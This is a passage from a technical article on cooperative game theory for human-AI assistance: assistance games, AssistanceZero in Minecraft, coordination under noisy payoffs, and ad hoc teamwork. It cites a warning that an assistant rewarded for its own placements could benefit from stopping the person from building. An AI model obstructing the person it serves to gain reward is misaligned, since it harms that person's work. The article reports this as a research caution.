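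The simplest such algorithm assigns a tray to one button at a time, always picking the tray that adds the most to the score. In the tray game it starts with the middle tray and ends at 5/6. With k buttons that don't themselves affect the payoff, it guarantees 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best score. This is ¾ for two buttons and falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as k grows. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a different algorithm that guarantees 1 − 1/e even when the buttons affect the payoff.

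They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game. The proof starts from the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. To turn this into a game, the proof makes each element a goal and each set a tray, and gives the human k buttons. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections where some k sets cover everything from collections where no k sets cover much more than 63%. Learners with a better guarantee could tell these cases apart by playing with randomly drawn goals, so randomised algorithms could quickly solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists consider intractable.

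The limit concerns the worst case in large games. In the tray game, a computer can simply check all nine assistant policies.

### One player holds still while the other adapts

A person who has found the best plan still has to get the robot to follow it. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' solution, the human runs a planning algorithm that chooses policies for both players, and then follows the human's policy. The robot learns its policy by trial and error. The best plan depends on which goals come up, which the human discovers only over time, so the plan sometimes has to change.

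Frequent changes to the code can ruin coordination. Suppose the middle tray is removed and the robot follows a simple rule for each button. It brings the same tray as last time if that tray was right, and the other tray if it was wrong. If the person sticks to one code, the robot makes at most one mistake per button. Each time the person changes the code, the robot makes at most two more mistakes.

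The person might also react to each mistake by swapping the meanings of the two buttons. If the players start with opposite codes, the first round is a mistake. The person then swaps both buttons, while the robot changes its reply only to the button that was pressed, so it now brings the same tray for both. They succeed until the person wants an item from the other tray. After that mistake, their codes are opposite again. Each cycle contains two mistakes and, on average, one success, so they succeed in only a third of rounds, compared with half if the robot guessed.

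Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' general result splits the assistance regret into two parts:

[α × (best pair) − (planned pair)] + [(planned pair) − (actual pair)].

Each term in parentheses is a total reward. The first bracket is the planner's own regret. In the second bracket, the planned and actual pairs have the same human policy, so the difference comes entirely from the robot. This difference is at most the robot's *tracking regret*, which compares the robot with one that adopts the best assistant policy as soon as the plan changes.

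If we ignore logarithms and the numbers of actions, the planner's regret grows as √T, and it changes its plan about √T times. A robot that tracks p different plans has a tracking regret of about √(Tp). With p = √T, this is √(T × √T) = T^(3/4), so the average loss per round shrinks as T^(−1/4).

The total falls to about √T if the players agree on a code for naming assistant policies before the game begins. When the plan changes, the human spells out the robot's new policy through a sequence of actions, and the robot adopts it without experimenting. In the game with three trays, four button presses are enough to name any of the nine policies. No method can improve on √T except by logarithmic factors, but it is not known whether players can reach it without a shared code.

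These rates describe how regret grows but don't measure how quickly a real pair would learn. For two buttons and three trays, the regret bound without a shared code stays above 0.1 per round until about 10¹³ rounds, even if its unspecified constant is only 1.

The human should lead because they can judge a plan before anyone tries it, while the robot can only find out what works by acting. If the robot led, it might keep bringing the middle tray for both buttons, and nothing the human did would help. As a follower, the robot needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it receives. It can run a separate learner for each human action. The T^(3/4) guarantee holds for any assistant algorithm with the best possible tracking regret, so the human and the robot need not have trained together.

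Players don't need a leader if neither has private information. In *Decentralized Multi-Player Q-Learning in Episodic Markov Decision Processes with Information Asymmetry*, Xu, Bi and Chang (2026) study players who see the same states and rewards but not each other's actions. If the players agree beforehand on a deterministic learning algorithm and a rule for breaking ties, their estimates are always identical, so each plays their part of the same joint action. Their regret grows at the same rate as a single controller's. This approach doesn't work when only one player sees the goal, because the players' estimates then differ.

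### What the leader has to be like

The theory requires much more of the human than of the robot. The human must know the payoff of every combination of goal and actions, and must run a particular optimisation algorithm. The human's plan also depends only on past goals, not on what the robot has done. A person who follows the plan keeps pressing A for the left tray however often the robot brings the wrong one, trusting the robot to learn eventually, but many people would probably try B instead.

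People may also be unsure what they want. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that methods for inferring preferences from choices can fail when people are still learning their own preferences. Such a person's behaviour would keep changing even if the robot did everything right.

The guarantee also requires that the goals don't depend on earlier play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe a game with three goals and two signals in which the assistant must name the goal. An adversary that chooses each goal after studying the players' past behaviour can hold them to an average of ½, while the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight would average at least ⅔. Few users are this hostile, but the theorem also doesn't cover a person who wants something different today because of what the robot brought yesterday.

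### Helping with only actions to go on

Sometimes the helper can't see its rewards. An exoskeleton, for example, can measure how its wearer moves but can't directly measure how much effort the movement takes. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) proposes a method for such cases that doesn't estimate the wearer's cost function.

Let x be the person's action, u the helper's action and f(x, u) the cost that both want to minimise. Isa's poster on the method (2026) describes it as a series of epochs. In epoch k, the helper commits to the policy

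u = uₖ₋₁ + νₖLₖ(x − xₖ₋₁),

where (xₖ₋₁, uₖ₋₁) is the joint action at the end of the previous epoch. The helper picks Lₖ at random from a fixed list, and the gain νₖ controls how strongly it responds to the person's movements. When both actions are single numbers, the policy is a straight line through the last joint action, and the person looks for the point on it with the lowest cost. That point becomes the start of the next epoch.

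Suppose f(x, u) = ½x² + ½u², and the players start at x = 0, u = 0.6, where the cost is 0.18.

1. The helper uses a slope of 1, so u = x + 0.6. The person's best choice is x = −0.3, which makes u = 0.3 and halves the cost to 0.09.
2. The helper uses a slope of −1, so u = 0.3 − (x + 0.3) = −x. The person moves to x = 0, which makes u = 0 and brings the cost to zero.

The helper has found its best action without observing any costs. Each line passes through the last joint action, so the person can always stay there, and a person who finds the lowest-cost point on the line never ends up worse off. But the helper has to vary the slope. If it had used a slope of 1 again, the line would have been the same and the cost would have stayed at 0.09.

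The proof of convergence needs three conditions. The cost must be smooth, the helper's slopes must allow movement in directions that reduce it, and f must satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

½‖∇f‖² ≥ μ(f − f*), for some μ > 0,

where f* is the lowest possible cost and ∇f is the gradient. The expected gap between the current cost and f* then shrinks by at least a constant factor in each epoch. If the person's learning is noisy, some error remains. A larger gain amplifies this noise, while a small one slows progress.

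The last condition rules out inferior equilibria. If neither player can reduce a smooth cost f by slightly changing their own action, and neither action is at the edge of its allowed range, then both partial derivatives of f are zero. The whole gradient is then zero, so the inequality forces f to equal f*. With this method, a helper can manage without seeing costs, but only in games where every such equilibrium is already a best one. It offers no guarantee in games like the climbing game.

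Here the uninformed helper keeps its strategy fixed during each epoch while the informed person adapts, the reverse of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' arrangement. A helper that sees no rewards cannot learn by trial and error, so it has to leave the search to the person.

In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) tested an earlier version on 80 people, ten at each of eight starting points. Participants moved a mouse to keep a circle as small as possible, and the circle's radius showed the cost from the worked example. In each of ten iterations, the machine tried two policies for ten seconds each and updated its estimate of the best joint action. In theory, if the person always responds perfectly, the error in the machine's action halves with each iteration after the first. The results followed the theory's predictions closely. The method also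 converged in three versions, with 20 people each, where one or both players had two-dimensional actions.

The participants were all new to the game, and the machine had not trained with them before. But the experimenters chose the cost and displayed it continuously, so the participants didn't have to consult their own preferences. The 2026 paper adds a task in which the helper and a reinforcement-learning agent balance a pole on a moving cart, and again reports consistent convergence.

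### Assistants trained in simulation

Another approach is to train an assistant with a simulated partner and then replace that partner with a person. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, did this with two agents on a 5 × 5 grid containing ten objects. The pair had to collect all the objects of one class, such as lemons, but only one agent, the principal, knew which class. The agents learned together, at first as independent learners with a memory of the current episode. The assistant received no rewards until the episode ended, so it had to infer the task by watching the principal.

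The table gives the pair's average reward, with and without a penalty of 0.4 each time the principal moved.

| | No penalty | Penalty for moving |
|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| With an assistant that has no memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| With the full assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| With an assistant that is told the task | 4.9 | 4.0 |

With the penalty, the assistant earned 3.2 of the 3.6 points. The principal moved just enough to show what to collect, and the assistant did most of the collecting.

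Woodward and colleagues gave the agents no separate message channel, hoping that people would understand signals made of ordinary movements. They then replaced the principal with human users the assistant had never trained with. These users scored significantly higher with the assistant than alone. In this game, a person who wants lemons walks towards them anyway, so their movements are informative even when they aren't meant as signals.

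Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, studied assistance games at a much larger scale. Their assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, but only the person sees the plan of the house. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and over 20,000 actions, although only a few actions are usually possible at any moment. The pair gains 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses 1 for each incorrect one.

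Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the human and trained the assistant to play a best response to it, rather than training both players together. Because the human model's policy is fixed, the assistant faces a single-agent problem with a hidden state.

Even so, an assistant trained with PPO learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong. Rewarding it only for its own actions and adding an extra incentive for placing correct blocks helped a little. But the two players then no longer share a payoff, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could benefit from stopping the person from building.

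AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding how to help. One neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action. It also estimates which assistant actions are promising and how much reward will follow. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate what might happen next before the assistant acts. The table shows results on new houses, with a model that imitates real players in place of the person.

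| | House completed | Human model's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human model alone | 71% | 200 | – |
| With the best PPO assistant | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| With AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

After training, the assistant did equally well without the search, so its advantage came from better training rather than extra computation during play.

The choice of human model also mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight. Two maximised reward, three imitated recordings of five people, and three combined imitation with planning. After ten minutes of building alone, real people had completed 80% of a house, the reward maximisers at least 99%, the imitators 30% to 41%, and the combined models 66% to 75%. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight. Assistants trained with the combined models did best overall. Those trained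 with the reward maximisers did worst, because training only with a fast and nearly faultless builder prepares an assistant poorly for other builders.

In the final test, after a practice round, 16 people each built a house under four conditions in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player. The assistant had not seen the people or the houses before. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human player. The imitator was trained on only nine recorded sessions of human help, so more data might narrow that gap. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

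## When each player has a different view of the rules

The person in an assistance game knows the payoffs exactly, and the robot knows that the person does. In other cooperative games, often neither player knows the payoffs exactly. For example, two robots may each estimate the same payoff from their own sensors. Their estimates may be nearly identical, but neither robot knows exactly what the other has measured.

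### A tie that two players see differently

*Buridan's ass in coordination games* (Jessica Taylor, 2018) shows how much harm a slight difference between the players' views of the rules can do. Two players each choose X or Y. Each gets 1 if both choose X, u if both choose Y, and 0 if they choose differently. The value of u is between 0 and 2, and neither player sees it. Instead, each gets a private reading, drawn independently and uniformly from u − ε to u + ε.

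Players who knew u could always get max(1, u) by choosing Y whenever u was above 1. When each player has only a private reading of u, the natural substitute is to choose Y if that reading is above 1. This works well unless u is close to 1. When u is exactly 1, each reading is equally likely to be above or below 1, so the players match half the time and average 0.5, although both choosing the same option would have given them 1.

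Taylor proved that no better rule exists. If the players choose independently given their readings, there is always some u for which they get at most max(1, u) − ½. Let τ(u) be the probability that player 1 chooses Y when the true value is u. A small change in u only slightly changes the distribution of readings, so τ is continuous. The proof then has three cases.

- If τ(0) is above ½, take u = 0. Only a match on X pays, and player 1 chooses X less than half the time, so the payoff is below ½.
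- If τ(2) is below ½, take u = 2. The payoff is at most 2τ(2) + (1 − τ(2)) = 1 + τ(2), which is below 1.5.
- Otherwise, τ equals ½ for some u between 0 and 2. Whatever player 2 does there, the players match with probability ½, so they get at most ½ max(1, u). Since max(1, u) is at least 1, this is no more than max(1, u) − ½.

The bound does not depend on ε. More accurate readings narrow the range of u in which the players do badly, but they do not improve the worst case. Even players who see u exactly have the same problem if their probability of choosing Y changes continuously with u.

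### One shared random number

The players can avoid the problem if both also see a random number R, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and independently of u. They use it to set a common cut-off,

c = 1 − √ε + 2√ε R,

and each chooses Y if its own reading is above c. They mismatch only if c falls between their two readings. The readings are at most 2ε apart and c ranges over an interval of width 2√ε, so this happens with probability at most √ε.

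The random cut-off sometimes leads both players to choose the worse option, but only when u is within √ε + ε of 1, so they lose little. Overall, they get at least max(1, u) − 2√ε − ε for every u. With ε = 0.0001, the shortfall is at most about 0.02, compared with at least 0.5 in the worst case without R. Taylor extended the method to all common-payoff games with finitely many actions. Each player applies the log-linear formula to their own readings, and the players use R to draw a joint action from it. The shortfall again approaches zero as the readings become more accurate.

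A Bayesian would object that players with a known prior over u do not need R. Their expected payoff with R is an average over the possible values of R, so at least one fixed value does as well as the average. If u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2 and ε = 0.01, players with a fixed cut-off of 1 mismatch in only about 0.3% of games.

Taylor accepts this but argues that a guarantee for every u is still useful if an adversary chooses u, or if the players can't model the situation well enough to be confident that near-ties are rare. Taylor compares this to Quicksort, an algorithm that sorts a list by repeatedly splitting it around one of its elements. Choosing that element at random works well on any list, while choosing it based on the lists one expects works better if those expectations are correct. A reader commented that any information the players share and the adversary lacks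 would work in place of randomness. If the adversary saw R before choosing u, they could set u equal to the cut-off, and the players would again match only half the time.

### Common knowledge and lost messages

The players could also try to compare their readings, but if messages can get lost, neither can be sure what the other has received. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses used the coordinated attack problem to show how hard common knowledge is to achieve.

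Two generals are camped on separate hills. An attack succeeds if both take part while the enemy is unprepared, and fails otherwise. Only the first general knows whether the enemy is prepared, and the enemy may capture any messenger. Suppose the generals insist on never making a failed attack. The second general cannot attack without a message that the enemy is unprepared. The first cannot attack without a confirmation, since the message may not have arrived. The second then needs to know that the confirmation arrived, and so on. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, explain that these generals can never attack, however they exchange unreliable messages.

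Generals who only want the best average result can do much better. If the army gains 1 from a successful attack and loses L from a failed one, the first general should attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, and the second whenever a message arrives. If the messengers are reliable enough, the generals almost always win when the enemy is unprepared.

The difficulty returns if each general cares only about his own division. Suppose a general who attacks alone loses L, where L > 1, while the one who stays behind gets 0. The generals confirm every message until one goes missing, and each message has probability e of going missing.

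1. If the second general hears nothing, either the enemy is prepared or the first message went missing. As long as the enemy is prepared with a probability above e, the first explanation is more likely, so he stays behind.
2. Suppose the first general sends a message and gets no confirmation. Either the message went missing, with probability e, or the confirmation did, with probability (1 − e)e. The chance that it was the message is therefore 1/(2 − e), which is above ½. The second general has then probably heard nothing and will stay behind, so the first does too.
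3. The same odds apply to a second general who has received one message but no reply to his confirmation, and to every later stage.

In the coordinated attack problem, neither general ever attacks, however many messages get through. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) applies this argument to two players who face one of two coordination games, when only one of them learns which. Even after the players exchange many confirmations, their situation is very different from one in which the game is common knowledge.

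Sending fewer messages can help the generals coordinate. If they agree on a single message with no confirmation, the first general doesn't expect a reply, so he doesn't worry when none comes. He believes the message arrived with probability 1 − e, and if e is small, both generals are willing to attack.

### When both players bear the loss

The collapse depends on who bears the loss from a mismatch. In a common-payoff version of the electronic mail game, the right action is A in state a and B in state b. Both players get M if they match on the right action, 0 if they match on the wrong one, and −L if their actions differ. State b occurs with probability p, and only player 1 sees the state. In state b, the players' computers exchange automatic confirmations until one gets lost.

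Suppose player 1 chooses A in state a and B in state b, and player 2 chooses B if at least one message arrives and A otherwise. Most of their choices are easy to check. In state a, player 1 knows that player 2 will choose A. After a confirmation, player 1 knows that player 2 will choose B, and after a message, player 2 knows that player 1 will choose B. The remaining cases are player 1's choice in state b without a confirmation and player 2's choice without a message.

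- **Player 1 is in state b but gets no confirmation.** Let z = 1/(2 − e) be the probability that the first message got lost. B is worth (1 − z)M − zL, and A is worth −(1 − z)L. B is better if (1 − e)M > eL.
- **Player 2 gets no message.** The state is b with probability pe/(1 − p + pe). A is better if this is below ½, which means that p is below 1/(1 + e).

The plan is therefore an equilibrium if messages are reliable enough and state b is not too likely. The table shows player 1's expected payoffs when no confirmation arrives, with M = 1, L = 2 and e = 0.01. In the middle column, only a player who chooses B alone bears the loss, as with the self-interested generals.

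| Player 1 chooses | Lone B player loses 2 | Both lose 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.99 |
| B | −0.51 | −0.51 |

A is safe for player 1 when losses are separate, because any loss would fall on player 2. When the players share the loss, neither action is safe and B is the better choice.

Morris and Shin give a more general explanation using *common p-belief*, which replaces "knows" in the definition of common knowledge with "believes with probability at least p". A general who bears his own losses attacks only if he puts the probability that the other will attack at L/(L + 1) or more, which is above ½ when L is above 1. If both generals bear the loss, the threshold falls to L/(2L + 1), which is always below ½. With endless confirmations, the enemy's unpreparedness never becomes common p-belief for any p of ½ or more. For p below ½, a sufficiently likely event is usually common p-belief however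 the players communicate. So if the generals share the loss and the enemy is very likely to be unprepared, there is always an equilibrium in which they nearly always attack together.

Separate payoffs cause a similar collapse in another of their examples. Two friends choose where to stand on a street, with a bar at one end for dry days and a restaurant at the other for wet ones. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is sometimes wrong. Each wants to stand near the other, and wants *the other* to be at the right end. Each therefore chooses a position only to match the other's, and with any chance of forecast error, the only equilibrium is to ignore the weather. But if both friends received the average of these two payoffs and forecasts were wrong 5% of the time, following the weather would average 0.425 and ignoring it would average 0. Their best joint plan would again be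 an equilibrium, so at least one equilibrium would use the forecast.

Sharing the loss restores the good equilibrium but does not remove the bad ones. In the electronic mail game with a common payoff, it is also an equilibrium for both players to choose A whatever the state or messages. This earns them 0 in state b, but if one player switched to B alone, both would lose L. With p = 0.3 and the numbers above, the players average 0.991 by following the messages and 0.7 by always choosing A. Compromises are unstable because if the players agreed to choose B only after, say, three confirmations, a player one message short would prefer to choose B as well.

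### Global games

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that small errors in what players observe can select an equilibrium without any messages between them. In their *global games*, each player observes the payoffs with a small private error, and the payoffs are sometimes so extreme that one action is best whatever the partner does.

For example, suppose that in a modified version of Taylor's game, a match on Y is worth u, a match on X is worth 1 − u and a mismatch is worth 0, where u is drawn uniformly from a wide range that extends below 0 and above 1. If the partner chooses Y with probability q, Y is the better choice when q is above 1 − u.

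1. When u is above 1, Y is better whatever the partner does, so a player whose reading is clearly above 1 chooses Y.
2. A player whose reading is about 1 thinks the partner's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower. The partner therefore chooses Y with a probability of at least about ½. That is more than enough, so this player also chooses Y.
3. The same reasoning applies to slightly lower readings, and continues down to ½, where Y needs a partner who chooses it half the time.
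4. From the other end, X is best when u is below 0, and the same argument extends this up to ½.

The only remaining rule is to choose Y when one's reading is above ½, which is also where Y pays more. In two-action games generally, the process selects the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise becomes small. This equilibrium is hunting hares in the stag hunt, but in a common-payoff game it is the one with the higher payoff.

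Taylor's original game has no such extreme at the upper end. Even at u = 2, a player whose partner chooses X does better by choosing X, so always choosing X remains an equilibrium. Global games also don't solve the problem of ties. In the modified game, players who follow the only remaining rule still mismatch half the time when u is exactly ½.

### Equilibria that survive small doubts

An equilibrium may depend on the players being certain of the payoffs. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, call an equilibrium robust if every game whose payoffs are almost always the original ones has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour. Some games have no robust equilibrium.

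Ui (1998), in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games*, proved that a joint action that uniquely maximises a game's potential function is robust in a slightly weaker sense. In a common-payoff game the potential is the payoff, so a unique best joint action is robust in this sense. Suppose that with probability 1 − η both players have the usual payoffs and each player knows their own payoffs, and that otherwise at least one of them has a reason to choose some particular action no matter what. Let G\* be the highest payoff in the matrix, G′ the second highest and G″ the lowest.

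1. Among all plans in which the committed players choose their fixed actions, take the one with the highest expected value of the usual payoff. It is an equilibrium for the same reason as any best joint plan.
2. It does at least as well as a plan in which ordinary players always choose their part of the best joint action. That plan has a value of at least (1 − η)G\* + ηG″.
3. If the best joint action occurs with probability q, the value is at most qG\* + (1 − q)G′. Combining the two bounds gives

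q ≥ 1 − η(G\* − G″)/(G\* − G′).

In the climbing game, where these payoffs are 11, 7 and −30, the fraction is 10.25. With a 1% chance of a committed player, there is still an equilibrium in which the players choose (A, A) about 90% of the time. With a 10% chance, the bound no longer guarantees that they ever choose (A, A).

These doubts concern whether the payoffs are the usual ones, whereas Taylor's players always see slightly wrong payoffs. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2023), in *Strict robustness to incomplete information*, also allow payoffs that are only close to the original ones. They prove a similar result under stricter conditions on the potential and on how the players' incentives relate to each other.

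Ui's theorem requires a unique maximum, so it does not help players choose between two identical levers. It also shows only that a good equilibrium exists nearby. Other equilibria may exist too, which is a serious limitation for learners. (A, A) is robust in the climbing game, but ordinary Q-learners reached it in only about one run in six. The theorem covers a partner who is occasionally committed to something odd, but a learner's partner acts almost at random for much of early training. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) shows that equilibrium analysis and best-response dynamics need different notions of approximate common knowledge. *Robust equilibria in continuous games* (Lotidis, Bambos and colleagues, 2025) studies both robustness to changed payoffs and stability under dynamics, but in games with continuous actions.

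Uncertainty in the original game adds another complication. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2025) describes a common-payoff game with two equally likely states. The players get 1 for matching in one state and 1 for differing in the other. Neither knows the state, so they average ½ whatever they do. Now suppose a hidden counter is odd in the first state and even in the second. Player 1 learns only which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on contains the counter, and player 2 learns only which of {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on contains it. Each pair has one odd and one even number, so each player still knows almost nothing about the state. But if both switch actions from each pair to the next, starting from the right actions, they score 1 every time. If the counter is very occasionally 0, and player 1 then has a dominant action, this alternating play is the only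 equilibrium.

No ordinary equilibrium of the original game resembles this behaviour, so none is robust. An analyst who knew how accurate each player's information was, but not how the two players' information was related, would miss the better outcome. The problem is milder in games where a higher action by one player makes a higher action more attractive to the other. Morris and Ui prove that if such a game has a potential, and a single equilibrium maximises the potential's expected value, that equilibrium is robust. In their version of a global game without extreme payoffs, ignoring the signals is an equilibrium, but in the robust equilibrium players switch actions according to the signal.

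### Learning from separate copies of the reward

Noisy rewards alone can give players different views of the payoffs. *Online Learning for Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chang, Jafarnia-Jahromi and Jain, 2021) studies players whose joint action determines the distribution of rewards. Players who see the same reward can keep identical estimates, as in Xu and colleagues' method. When each player instead gets a separate reward from the same distribution, an algorithm designed for a shared reward can lose a constant amount per round, even though the players now see each other's actions.

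Suppose each player tries every joint action equally often and then commits to the one that looks best. If two joint actions are equally good, noise in the rewards may lead the players to commit to different ones. *Optimal Cooperative Multiplayer Learning Bandits with Noisy Rewards and No Communication* (Chang and Lu, 2023) avoids this by having the players keep a common list.

1. Before play, they agree on an order for all the joint actions, and then work through the list repeatedly.
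2. Each player keeps a confidence interval for the average reward of every joint action.
3. If the next joint action's interval lies entirely below another's, the player refuses to play its part and chooses a different action.
4. The partner sees this, and both strike that joint action off the list.

The players' estimates remain private, but their actions are public, so both players always have the same list. If two joint actions are equally good, the players keep alternating between them and lose nothing. The total loss compared with always playing the best joint action grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Multiplayer Information Asymmetric Contextual Bandits* (2025) extends this line of work to rewards that also depend on the circumstances of each round. Chang and Lu's method still requires the players to agree in advance on the order of the list and on what a refusal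 means.

### When a difference in knowledge helps

A player's uncertainty about the partner can also help the partner escape a bad equilibrium. In *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games*, Rasmusen (2017) considers two players who each choose a number from 0 to 100 in every round. If both choose x, each gets a payoff that rises with x, and mismatches are penalized. There is a tiny chance that a player can only ever choose one number, which the partner does not know.

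Suppose the game lasts 20 rounds. In each round, each player gains x if both choose x and loses 500 if their choices differ. Both expect to choose 5 throughout, for a total of 100 each. If player 1 chooses 100 in the first round, player 2 concludes that player 1 can choose nothing else and chooses 100 from then on. Each loses 500 once and gains 100 in each of the other 19 rounds, for a total of 1,400. An equilibrium in which both always choose w therefore survives only if 20w is at least 1,400, so w must be at least 70. (Rasmusen gives 92.5, but this does not follow from the example's numbers.) As the number of rounds grows, the average payoff per round in every pure-strategy equilibrium approaches 100.

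Both players receive the same payoff in this example, although the general model allows them to lose different amounts when they mismatch. The private information concerns which actions are available, not their payoffs. Pretending works because player 2 has nothing to lose by believing player 1. In the battle of the sexes, where the players prefer different equilibria, the same kind of uncertainty removes both pure equilibria and leaves a randomised one that is worse for both players. The argument also requires player 2 to draw a strong conclusion from one surprising move, and a learner that interpreted the 100 as exploration would go back to 5.

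Nikolaychuk (2012), in *Does it Pay to Know More in Games of Incomplete Information?*, tested the effect of one-sided knowledge on 124 people. Each person played three games against computer programs, with 50 rounds per game, and saw only their own payoffs. None of the games had a common payoff, but one was a stag hunt. In that game, each player got 2 if both hunted the stag, 0 for hunting the stag alone, and 1 for hunting a hare, whatever the other player did.

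When the person knew the payoffs and the program did not, the pair earned 0.35 more per round in the stag hunt than when neither knew them. Informed people hunted the stag more often, and the program learned to follow. Of the gain, 0.20 went to the program and 0.15 to the person. The informed people still earned less than they would have by always hunting the stag, which Nikolaychuk attributes partly to impatience.

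The effect also depended on who had the information and how they used it. A simple program that knew the payoffs raised the joint total by 0.18 when paired with an uninformed person, but a more sophisticated one that tried to predict the person's behaviour brought no significant change. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by exploiting the other, informing the person lowered the joint total. The stag hunt result shows that a pair can do better with one informed player than with none. The experiment had no condition in which both players knew the payoffs, so it cannot show whether one informed player is better than two.

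## Partners who never agreed to the same training rule

Zero-shot coordination assumes that every designer has adopted the same learning rule. People haven't adopted one, and another company's agent may have trained under a different rule. In 2010, Peter Stone and colleagues described the broader problem of ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without any prior coordination. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, since it says that teammates in ad hoc teamwork may have trained with different algorithms.

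This changes what the agent should aim for. Each designer now controls only one side, so a rule that does well when both sides follow it is no longer enough. If P is the distribution of partners the agent may meet, the designer wants the policy π that maximises

E J(π, π′), averaged over partners π′ from P.

The two aims can require different levers. In the ten-lever game, nine levers give a reward of 1 and one gives 0.9. Other-play chooses the 0.9 lever, so two agents that both use it get 0.9. Now suppose the partners are people, of whom 50% pull the leftmost lever, which gives 1, 30% pull the 0.9 lever, and the rest are split evenly among the other eight. The expected reward is then 0.5 for the leftmost lever and only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for the 0.9 lever. Other-play cannot single out the leftmost lever, but an ad hoc agent can choose it if it knows what its partners do.

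Once P is fixed, the partner's policy is another hidden part of the environment, and the agent has no equilibrium left to select. The hard part is learning P, or doing well without knowing it.

### A few observations of the group

An agent that will join an existing group can learn from watching it. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, assume that the designer has a small set of observations, each pairing a state with the action a group member took in it. The observations are too few for the agent to learn a good policy by imitation, but if the group is already playing some equilibrium, the agent only needs to work out which one. For example, if everyone in a country drives on the same side of the road, observing one car on one street is enough to show which side that is, whereas imitation alone would teach the agent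 only how to drive on that street.

In a small game, the designer could list all the equilibria and choose the one that makes the observations most likely. Larger games have too many, so Lerer and Peysakhovich add the observations to self-play. Each agent i learns to maximise

J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) + λ Σ log πᵢ(a | s), summed over the observed pairs (s, a),

where π₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' policies and λ sets the weight of the observations.

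Forcing agents to copy the observed actions throughout training can create equilibria that the real game lacks. Suppose five agents each choose A or B, and each earns the number of others who made the same choice. Normally, all five choose A or all five choose B. If the designer forces one agent to choose A, the other four can settle on B, and none of those four gains by switching. Letting λ shrink to zero during training avoids this problem, although a constant λ worked well in the experiments.

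Lerer and Peysakhovich also prove a result for a simpler procedure, in which two players take turns choosing best replies and the observations affect only their starting policies. The result applies to games where a player who moves closer to a convention never moves the partner's best reply further from it. In these games, every starting point that leads to the group's convention without observations still does with them, and the right observations make more starting points lead there.

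In one experiment, ten agents drove around a grid, and separate self-play runs settled on different sides of the road. With a few observations per agent, the new method came close to the reward of agents that had trained together, while imitation alone did not. In a version of the stag hunt, the method also found conventions that self-play rarely reaches, so observations can help agents reach an equilibrium that is hard to learn, as well as choose between equally good ones. But the method requires a group with a stable convention and a record of its behavior.

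### Training with a varied population

Without such records, a designer can train artificial partners. In fictitious co-play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, the designer first trains many pairs by self-play with different random seeds and saves copies of them at several stages of training. The late copies play well and follow conventions that differ from pair to pair, while the early copies play poorly. The designer then trains one new agent to earn the highest average reward with partners drawn at random from this collection.

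This works well if one reply does well with every partner. In the game where A and B each give 2 with a matching partner and −2 with a clashing one, and C always gives 1, a population split evenly between A and B makes C the best reply. It helps much less in the game with ten levers. Self-play partners each pull one of the nine levers that give 1, so the best reply is whichever lever is most common in the population, and that lever may differ in another designer's population.

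When play lasts longer, the best reply is often to watch the partner and adapt, but training may not find it. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a signalling game with 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob can guess the number, which earns 1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or bail out for 0. He then learns the number.

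If all 24 codes are equally likely, a Bob who never adapts should always bail out, because guessing scores −0.5 on average. A Bob who remembers what each signal meant can bail out the first time he sees each of three signals and decode everything else, which scores about 13 in total. Ni and colleagues found that a single agent trained with the whole population drifted towards a fixed compromise as the population grew.

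Their remedy is to sort the partners into groups whose members do well in cross-play and train a specialist for each group. During play, a separate network infers the partner's intentions from its behaviour, and the agent switches to the specialist for the most similar group. In Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, this method did better than a single best reply, by a margin that grew with the size of the population.

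### Conventions that clash on purpose

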